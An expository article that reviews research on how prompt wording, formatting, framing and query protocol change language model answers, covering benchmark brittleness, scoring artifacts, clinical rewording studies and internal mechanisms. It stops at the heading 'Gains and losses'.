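# How Prompt Wording and Query Protocol Change What Language Models Predict

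## What is being measured when a language model is asked for a prediction

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers change when someone words or formats the same request differently. Answers can also depend on the query protocol, which determines whether the model gets each question in a fresh prompt, all of them in one prompt, or one after another in a conversation. Both effects matter when people treat a model's answers as measurements, as they do when they score models on exams, have one model grade another's work, or use a model in place of an expensive experiment or a survey respondent. The result depends on both the model and how it was asked, so changing the wording or protocol can change the result.

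### How an answer comes out of a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An illustration in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model that takes the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. To produce a longer text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each new token therefore depends on the whole prompt and on the tokens already generated.

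The network first computes a raw score $z$ for each token. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $s$ is everything in the context so far and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. The probability of "yes" is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" has come to mean greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature the program samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities.

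Evaluators can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers, without having it write anything. For a sentiment task, they give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability. For longer answers, they add up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens, often dividing by the number of tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Many commercial services hide these probabilities, so evaluators must let the model write and then extract an answer from the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this adds variance from prompt formatting and from the extraction step. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of higher-level mathematics, ranks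 answers by log-probability for models with downloadable weights and uses generated text for the rest, so the two groups are tested in slightly different ways.

The method used to read a model's answer affects the result even when the underlying probabilities stay the same. If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding gives "yes" 100 times out of 100, sampling at temperature 1 gives it about 55 times, and reading the probability directly gives 0.55. None of these methods is a mistake, but someone who saw only the greedy answers would think the model strongly favored "yes", when its probability was only slightly above one half.

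### Why the wording and the protocol belong in the condition

One can write an elicited answer as a random draw:

$$y \sim P(y \mid \text{question}, \text{data}, \text{prompt text}, \text{protocol})$$

The data are the evidence in the prompt, the prompt text is the instructions, wording and layout around that evidence, and the decoding settings stay fixed. The notation follows *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026), which studies models that predict an unknown function from a few observed points. Lei and Cooper call the resulting distribution a "belief", but they use the term only for predictions that a user can observe, and it implies nothing about the model's internal state.

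A forecast should depend on the question and the evidence, not on the layout of the page, but nothing in how a language model works enforces this. The model's input is a single string. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) writes it out as instructions, context, prompt, item and answer options joined end to end. The model receives the question's meaning only through its wording, and two phrasings with the same meaning are different token sequences that generally produce different probabilities. The difference may be far too small to notice when one answer dominates, but when two answers are nearly tied, a small shift is enough to change which one is more probable.

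The protocol enters by the same route, because it determines which other questions and answers are in the string.

### Three forecasting questions, asked three ways

Suppose an analyst wants probabilities for three events: the central bank cuts its rate in March, inflation is below 3% in June, and unemployment is above 5% in December.

With one-at-a-time querying (also called "pointwise" or "single-item"), the analyst sends three separate prompts, each with the same background and one question, so no answer can affect another.

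With joint querying (called "battery" or "batch prompting" in some papers), one prompt lists all three questions and the model returns three numbers in one completion. The model writes the March figure first, so the June figure depends on it. The March figure can also differ from the one the model would give if asked about March alone, because the prompt includes the other two questions.

With sequential querying, the analyst asks about March, June and December in the same conversation, waiting for each answer before asking the next question. When the model forecasts December, its context includes the two earlier questions and their answers. The March forecast has the same context it would have had if March were the only question, provided the template is the same.

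If the model has just put the chance of a March cut at 70%, its later figures may well shift to fit a likely cut. This suits an analyst who wants one coherent scenario rather than three separate judgements. In practice, the choice between asking questions together and asking them separately often depends on cost. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) counted the calls and input tokens needed to ask one simulated respondent 16 questions in *QSTN*, a software package for putting questionnaires to language models. Asking them separately took 16 calls and 4,288 input tokens, while asking them jointly took one call and 723 tokens. Asking them sequentially took 8,216 tokens, since each call has to include the conversation so far.

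### Run noise, prompt variance, bias and error

People often use "noise" or "inconsistency" for four different things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose an analyst asks a model what percentage of the bills in a legislature's last session became law, and the true figure is 40 percent. The analyst writes four wordings of the question and runs each three times with greedy decoding.

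| Prompt variant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 62 | 62 | +22 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | +5 |
| C | 57 | 57 | 57 | +17 |
| D | 52 | 52 | 52 | +12 |

Run noise is the spread between repeated runs when the analyst changes nothing. Here it is zero, because prompt A returns 62 every time and prompt B returns 45 every time. Prompt variance is the spread between wordings, which here is 17 points. An analyst who ran only prompt A, even a thousand times, would miss this difference and could report 62 with no uncertainty.

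Bias is the part of the miss that all the runs of a protocol share. The four wordings average 54, which is 14 points too high, and more wordings of the same kind would only pin down the 54 more firmly. Error is the distance of one particular answer from the truth. For prompt A, the error of 22 consists of 14 points of bias and 8 points peculiar to that wording. For prompt B it is 14 minus 9. Prompt B looks like the best prompt, but it owes its good score to a quirk that happens to offset most of the bias, and one question gives no reason to expect the same luck on the next. (Had the analyst sampled at temperature 1 and drawn a 66 under prompt A, a further 4 points of run noise would have come on top.)

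The analyst can measure the first two without knowing the true figure. Measuring bias and error requires the true figure, or at least an agreed reference. If joint querying gave an average of 47 over the same four wordings, the analyst would know that the protocols differ by 7 points but, without the true figure, could not tell which to prefer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this distinction in the traditional terms of measurement theory, treating the spread as a matter of reliability and whether a judge is correct as a matter of validity, which takes outside data to establish. Bias is harder to find in forecasts because a single outcome hardly tests a probability. An event with a correct 70% forecast still fails to happen three times in ten, so it takes many resolved questions to find a bias.

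In real models, unlike in the table, run noise remains at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arise because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the company switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses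 were identical.

This remaining variation usually matters only for close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Long chains of written reasoning are the exception, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, because an early divergence can grow over the rest of the text. Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

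Making a model repeatable also does nothing about the other three quantities, and it can hide information. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same two business models 100 times in identical words and recorded the probability of the answer "A", which ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Every value is above one half, so greedy decoding would have returned "A" each time, and the recorded answers would not have shown the variation. Improving a model's answers also does not necessarily make them more repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repaired prompts that left the answer format unclear, along with the parsers that read the answers; average quality improved, but the variance between runs did not change.

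Published papers do not all divide the variance in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "data noise", which comes from the particular questions in a test, from "prediction noise", and counts prompt formatting as one possible source of the latter. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives prompt changes their own component but ran each version of each item only once, so that component also includes any run noise and is an upper bound on the variance due to prompt changes. Messing's model has separate terms for repeated runs, prompts, items and judges. Anyone comparing "noise" across these papers has to check which sources each figure includes.

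### What the answers are for

How much wording matters depends on the target quantity, which is what the measurement is supposed to estimate. On a benchmark with an answer key, the target is usually a model's accuracy on a certain kind of question, and differences between wordings are a nuisance to average out. Many tasks have no answer key, so a second model often acts as judge. For example, Messing had several models decide whether a response crosses a safety line for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. With a model as judge, wording can affect both the response and the verdict.

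When a model serves as a surrogate for an unknown function, the spread of its answers matters as well as the prediction. Lei and Cooper give a model a few pairs of *x* and *y* and ask for *y* at a new *x*. An optimiser then uses both the prediction and its uncertainty to choose the next experiment, so a model that gives the same confident number every time helps little if many curves would fit the points.

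A similar problem arises when models stand in for people. Kreutner and colleagues had models play 7,530 participants of the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and rate their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. The target includes the distribution of the human answers, so a model could match the average and still fail by making everyone in a group answer alike.

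### The same problem in human surveys

Survey researchers encountered these problems decades earlier. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow such speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Frankovic adds that gaps this large are the exception. In a 1989 version about a speech by an "admitted communist", the corresponding figures were 35% and 34%.

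Question order also changes answers. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when that question came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in December 2008, 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just rated George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% if they had not. Pollsters respond by giving different versions to random halves of the sample and by shuffling the order of questions. Pew notes that shuffling spreads the effect evenly over the questions without removing it.

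Researchers can compare question wordings more easily on models than on people. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, advises against asking the same person both versions of a question, because people remember their first answer, try to stay consistent with it, or look for a difference in meaning that would explain the repetition. Comparing two groups avoids this problem but shows only the net change, so respondents who would have switched in opposite directions cancel out. A model retains nothing from one fresh prompt to the next, so a researcher can give it both wordings of every item, as often as the budget allows, and see which answers change. Sequential querying loses this advantage because it puts earlier answers back into the context.

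The survey analogy misleads in another respect, because a thousand runs of one prompt are draws from one distribution rather than answers from a thousand people. More runs reduce only the run-to-run noise.

Anyone measuring a model's prompt sensitivity has to decide which rewordings still ask the same question, and the result depends on that decision. The same issue arises in surveys. In January 2003, Pew found 68% in favour of military action in Iraq, and 43% when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". The added words introduce a new consideration, so it is fair to say that the second group answered a different question. It is much harder to say that "not allow" and "forbid" ask different questions, although Frankovic suggests that "allow" may carry a hint of approval.

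## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in formatting, such as letter case, spacing and the separators between fields. For the open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. The average spread over more than 50 tasks was about 10 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting), switching to a larger model or using one trained to follow instructions did not remove the effect. The paper also cites a June 2023 post by the researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who saw a model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rise by 6 to 10 points when the options were labelled "(A)" instead of "A".

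The 76-point figure is the worst case for one open model from 2023, and nobody should expect it from a current system. Researchers have since studied which surface changes still lower the accuracy of stronger models, and how much of the reported sensitivity came from how the answers were scored.

### Typos and stray characters do more damage than paraphrase

*Brittlebench*, which a team at Meta revised in October 2026, covers eight models and six public multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The team altered the prompts in four ways. Word-level changes introduce typos, delete small words such as "of", insert extra spaces, or split and merge words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement, which goes a little beyond rewording. The fourth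 method is paraphrasing, in which GPT-4o rewrote each question with different vocabulary, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

Three experts and GPT-5 checked samples of the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words) to see whether the questions kept their meaning. A change passed if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 rejected 5 of 2,400 cases and agreed with the experts 94% of the time. The rejected changes damaged critical words, for example by splitting "greater than".

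This shows that the questions could still be answered, but not that they were as easy to read. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few careless typists make that many errors. People might also score lower on questions with so many typos.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

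| Model | Accuracy on clean prompts (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
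| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Word-level damage lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and model size made little difference. Paraphrasing lowered scores by less than 1.2 points for all but one model. Part of this gap arises because the table groups six word-level changes but only three kinds of paraphrase, so the word-level group has more chances to include a harmful one. But the pattern also holds for individual changes. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.28 points, while the worst kind of paraphrase lowered it by 0.38.

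The two Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on the paraphrased questions than on the originals. The Meta team suggests that GPT-4o may have standardized the language when it rewrote the questions, which would make them easier. If so, the small effects apply to machine paraphrases like these, and the varied ways people phrase questions could lower scores more.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing up to 5.66 points from paraphrasing and 0.77 from padding. The team ran it with minimal internal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs when it reasons at length. The 5.66-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 12.35 when the team resampled the six benchmarks. Spaces around punctuation marks lowered GPT-5's score by 3.68 points and no other model's by more than 1.1. If some of these public questions appeared word for word in GPT-5's training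 data, changes to the wording would hurt its score and padding would not. *Brittlebench* did not test this explanation, and it can't account for all of the losses, because adding a persona leaves the question unchanged and still lowered GPT-5's score by 4 points.

The headline loss of about 21 points comes from the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered its score to 10.67%. Random guessing would score between 20% and 25% on these tests, so the 10.67% score suggests that many answers were unreadable rather than wrong. Qwen3 8B lost more. With worked examples, quotation marks lowered its score by 27.34 points, and some pairs of changes lowered its MMLU score by about 45 points.

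#### What happens to rankings

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes cases where only two nearly tied models traded places, so rank correlation gives a better idea of how much the rankings changed. It equals 1 when two rankings are identical, and with six models it drops to 0.94 when one pair of neighbours swaps. For most of the changes, *Brittlebench* found average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, roughly what two or three such swaps would produce.

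Quotation marks and line breaks had larger effects, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. On clean prompts, Qwen3 8B scores higher than Qwen3 4B (78.5% to 75.7%), but with quotation marks around the prompt it scores lower (62.0% to 68.5%). Someone choosing between the two by benchmark score would therefore pick a different model depending on whether the prompts were in quotation marks.

#### Reasoning and free-form answers

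Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly. The team tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most harmful word-level changes: typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without written reasoning, and from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with it. They also seem to have made the reasoning itself slightly worse, since GPT-5, acting as judge, rated it about two points lower on a 100-point scale.

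Models can fail in other ways on tasks that need longer answers. On HumanEval, a test of code writing, word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model copied stray spaces from the prompt into its code, which then did not run. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, whereas Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points with padding and gained almost 12 with augmentation.

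### How much of this comes from the marking?

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example that shows why the scoring method matters. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and offers four diagnoses. It asks for the reply in JSON, a structured data format, with fields named "answer" and "explanation". The model correctly chooses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the prompt is reworded with different vocabulary, the model makes the same diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". When the sentence structure is changed, it chooses pulmonary edema. A program that looks for a field called "answer" would mark both replies as failures, although only the second gives the wrong diagnosis.

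Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that most of the sensitivity found in earlier studies came from scoring errors. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions, the way they requested a response and the labels on the options, but did not change the task's content. The team scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. The alternative let the model write an answer, then used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether it matched the correct one.

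On ARC, a set of school science questions, the traditional method gave Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google, accuracies from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the traditional method to 0.92 with the judge.

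This is strong evidence against comparing option probabilities across templates. It is weaker evidence about rigid text matching, because the two methods also differ in how they get the answer. One reads probabilities and the other has the model write. NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, gives a cleaner comparison because both methods mark written answers. The rank correlation there was 0.59 when a program counted words shared with the reference answer and 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, where the program could recognize equivalent expressions, it was 0.959 with the program and 0.965 with the judge. So evaluators need a marking method that accepts a correct answer however it is written, which doesn't have to be a judge.

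The judge can also add variation. When Gemini marked its own answers on ARC, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. For the other models, the choice of judge made little difference.

### Prompts that never state the task

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that vague prompts cause much of the sensitivity to wording. Many sensitivity studies borrowed a minimal prompt style from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Such a prompt might contain a film review followed by "Sentiment:", with no instruction and no list of permitted answers. The model may well continue with more remarks about the film, so the researcher has to look up the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" even though the model was unlikely to produce either word.

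One study compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the labels, using three classification datasets and three sizes of Llama. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, stating the task and labels raised accuracy on the film-review dataset SST2 from 69.2% to 85.4% and cut the standard deviation from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 57.0% and the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points.

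Under the minimal prompts for SST2, this model gave "negative" an average probability of 0.006 and "positive" 0.019, so about 97% of the probability went to other tokens. With instructions, the averages were 0.228 and 0.298. Prompts that gave the labels higher probability tended to have higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.757 for Llama 3.1, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 and 0.337 for Llama 2.

The ratio between two very small label probabilities can carry a good deal of information. When Pecher and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, the better minimal prompts produced label probabilities of about 0.0002 and still reached 75% accuracy, compared with 25% for random choices. The better instruction prompts produced probabilities near 0.1 but reached only 66%. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that decisions based on very small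 probabilities are more or less random.

They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct label from the numbers in one layer of a model. If a probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the answer, whether or not the model uses it. For Llama 3.1 and 3.2, probe accuracy was high in the middle layers under both prompt styles, peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance near the output. The team infers that the models can do the task internally but fail when they have to express the result. This inference calls for caution because the researchers trained each probe on labelled examples, from which it learned the task, while the model had only the vague prompt.

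Instructions did not always help. They lowered accuracy for the base versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 on SST2, and for the base versions of all three models on AG News. Including two labelled examples per class was the most reliable remedy. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 on SST2, this raised accuracy under the minimal prompts from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points.

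### What those explanations leave over

*Brittlebench* avoids the two most serious problems in the older studies, vague prompts and comparing label probabilities. It told each model to choose an option and put the letter inside an answer tag, and it read the written reply. The word-level changes still lowered scores by 6 to 10 points.

Some of the measured loss may come from badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones. A program read the letter from the tag, so a model that chose the right answer but wrote the tag incorrectly scored zero on that question. The test of step-by-step reasoning excluded every question whose answer the program could not extract. In that test, the three word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. Unreadable answers could explain part of the difference,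 but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the reasoning test also appears to pool all the questions, whereas the main results give each benchmark equal weight. The loss in the reasoning test still shows that the changes led the model to give more wrong answers.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues rewrote the template without adding errors to the question. The nearest equivalent in *Brittlebench* is paraphrase, which barely changed most models' performance. The large losses in *Brittlebench* came from damaged words and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues' 12 templates did not include. Of these results, GPT-5's loss under paraphrase fits worst with the view that sensitivity is mainly an artefact.

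Hua and colleagues' own figures also show that a model's accuracy can stay steady across templates while its answers to individual questions change. To check the judge, they had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verdict was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions. On ARC it was 86%, so about one question in seven changed between right and wrong at least once. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC still hardly moved, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

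Unanimity over 12 templates is a demanding standard because a single odd result breaks it. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for agreement on GPQA implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different verdicts on at most about 16% of the questions. This disagreement is limited, but it is enough to affect a comparison. With the judge, the average rank correlation on GPQA for the four open models was still only 0.50. An evaluator measuring average accuracy can tolerate errors that cancel out, but those errors still affect a user who asks one hard question.

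### Clinical questions

Medicine is a good field for studying single answers because a patient gets one diagnosis, not an average. But rewording is also harder to do safely in medicine, because the usual software for measuring sentence similarity rates "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar, although they mean opposite things.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, checked carefully that their rewordings kept the original meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 exam questions ten times, with instructions to leave every clinical fact unchanged. They then ran three models that judge whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if at least two of the three found that it and the original each followed from the other. Two other language models and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 remaining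 rewordings, which left 1,761.

The team tested 16 open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, some of them trained on medical text. The average flip rate, the share of rewordings that changed the model's answer, ranged from 7% to 17%. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. Medical training did not reliably help. Recasting the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language were the most disruptive edits, while expanding abbreviations or switching to the passive voice had little effect. A service that takes questions from both doctors and patients may therefore give them different answers to the same question.

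This study also compared the probabilities of the option letters, so the objection from Hua and colleagues applies. It is weaker than usual here because only the question changed, while the template and the letters stayed fixed. A standing preference for the letter A, for instance, would affect every version of a question alike. A bigger reservation is that the models are small and the team ran them in compressed form. At full precision, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on one of the two question sets fell from 7% to 3%, and the share of questions whose correctness changed fell from 20% to 12%.

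Stability is also a poor guide to quality. Rewording changed whether Qwen2.5 1.5B was correct on only 15% of questions, the lowest share of any model, but it got only 29% of the questions right in the original wording. With five options per question, guessing would get 20%. A model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers for rewording to change. The models' confidence was not much help either. Mistral 7B's confidence averaged 0.91 on the same questions, but it answered only 38% of them correctly.

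### What changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 try to explain why a harmless edit can change a model's answer. The first, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026), starts from the hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The network computes the probability of the next token from the final hidden state. Two wordings of a question produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$, and Liu and Chu examine how much the probability of the correct token can differ between them.

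The gradient, written $\nabla_h \log P$, gives the change in the log-probability when each number in the hidden state moves slightly. For a small difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, a standard approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\Delta \log P \approx \nabla_h \log P(h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

A sum of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives a ceiling:

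$$|\Delta \log P| \le \|\nabla_h \log P(h_0)\| \times \|\Delta h\|$$

Rewording a question can change the answer a lot only if the model's internal representations of the two wordings are far apart or its output is very sensitive to differences between them. In Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and Chu found that the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity, shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the upper limit on how much the answer could change rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers bring pictures of the same class closer together. They argue that a language model pushes equivalent prompts apart and has to learn the right answer for each separately.

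The actual change may be far smaller than the ceiling. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, the gradient was (0.1, 0), and two wordings differed by (0, 70). The ceiling would be 0.1 × 70 = 7, enough to multiply the probability by about 1,100. But the approximate change would be zero, because the wordings differ only in the second number, where the gradient is zero. The approximation may also be inaccurate here, because it assumes a small difference and 70 may not be small.

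The comparison with the image classifier is also flawed. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to length 1 before measuring, and two lists of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart. The language model's figure of 70 must therefore come from unscaled lists, whose lengths tend to grow from layer to layer, and this may account for some of the increase in distance.

Other parts of the study don't depend on the ceiling. When the researchers forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell, so the distance between them is partly a cause of the sensitivity. On Qwen1.5 4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This order helps explain the *Brittlebench* results, since a typo often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most of the words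 whole. The study shows a plausible mechanism, but all its models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is in large ones.

Liu and Chu also report that the template usually explains more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question does. The template can shift these scores without changing the order of the four answer letters. A template that makes a letter the likely continuation will raise the scores of A, B, C and D together, and one that makes a sentence likely will lower them all, as the minimal prompts did for Pecher and colleagues.

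The probes could recover the answer from the middle layers whatever the prompt style. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a hidden state can change a lot and still keep the part that separates right answers from wrong ones. Pecher and colleagues also appear to have trained and tested each probe on the same prompt. If so, the probe could adapt to wherever the information was under that prompt.

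#### Combinations of words

The second study, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, asks which combinations of words push a model towards its answer. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning comes from the pair and not from either word. To measure such an effect, one hides words behind a blank token and watches the model's score $v$ for the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, with the rest of the sentence hidden, the interaction is

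$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

If the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with "green" alone, 0.2 with "hand" alone and 1.5 with both, the interaction is 1.2. The same calculation works for larger groups, with alternating plus and minus signs. All the interactions, including those of single words, add up exactly to the model's score. But this is true of any function, so it does not show that the network computes its score from these interactions.

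The team then changed small details of the template, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and recalculated. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a template change altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed direction, and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer did not change. The words in a question can therefore influence the model differently after a template change even if the answer stays the same, and a third wording might change the answer.

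Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less instability in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and with prompts that contained worked examples. The first example accounted for most of the reduction from adding examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were less stable than ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that changing the template can send the same question through different parts. In each comparison, the improvement came mainly from interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words stayed unstable.

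The way interactions are calculated may explain part of that last result. An interaction among 10 words combines 1,024 scores, most of them from sentences with many blanks. If a new template shifted each score independently, the typical error in the interaction would be 32 times as large as the typical shift in a single score, compared with twice as large for a pair of words. Interactions among many words would then look unstable even in a model that handled them well.

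Pecher and colleagues found the same benefit from worked examples, but *Brittlebench* did not find it consistently. With examples in the prompt, rankings were steadier, yet the loss from typos grew from 7.5 to 18.3 points for Qwen3 32B, and the loss from quotation marks grew for Qwen3 8B and shrank for Llama 3.3 70B. This may be because examples mainly teach a model what form its answer should take, which *Brittlebench* already specified in its instructions. Examples of well-formed answers also do not correct typos in the question.

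## Framing the task: presuppositions, gains and losses, rating scales and forecasting instructions

Framing is wording that changes how a task is presented. A prompt can give the same odds as a chance of success or a chance of failure, mention one of the possible answers, or ask for a score from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. Paraphrases mostly scatter a model's answers, whereas a frame tends to push many answers the same way. As a rough model, one can write an answer as

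$$y = \mu + b_f + e_w$$

where $\mu$ is the answer without either influence, $b_f$ is the push from the frame, and $e_w$ is the effect of the particular wording. Averaging over many wordings that share a frame shrinks $e_w$ towards zero but leaves $b_f$ as it was. Averaging over two opposite frames recovers $\mu$ only if they push equally hard in opposite directions, which nobody can check without a reference answer.

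### When should the answer change?

A model is not always wrong to change its answer when the wording changes. The first check is whether the same fact would settle both versions of the question. If not, the question has changed and the two answers are not comparable. A persona prompt, for example, changes whose opinion the model should give.

When the same fact settles two versions of a question, the answer should differ only if one version contains information that a careful reader could not work out from the other. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure" contain the same information, so the difference is an irrelevant cue and any shift in the answer is an error. If one version adds information, such as a news report or a hint about the shape of an unknown function, the answer may properly change.

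Legitimate information can still make answers worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news improved some of language models' forecasts but harmed others, partly because the models relied on rumours or gave recent events too much weight.

In ordinary conversation, the choice between stating a success rate and a failure rate can carry information. A doctor who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be hinting at doubts, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to pick up on this. In an experiment, though, a template produces both versions, so the choice doesn't reflect anyone's doubts.

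### Gains and losses

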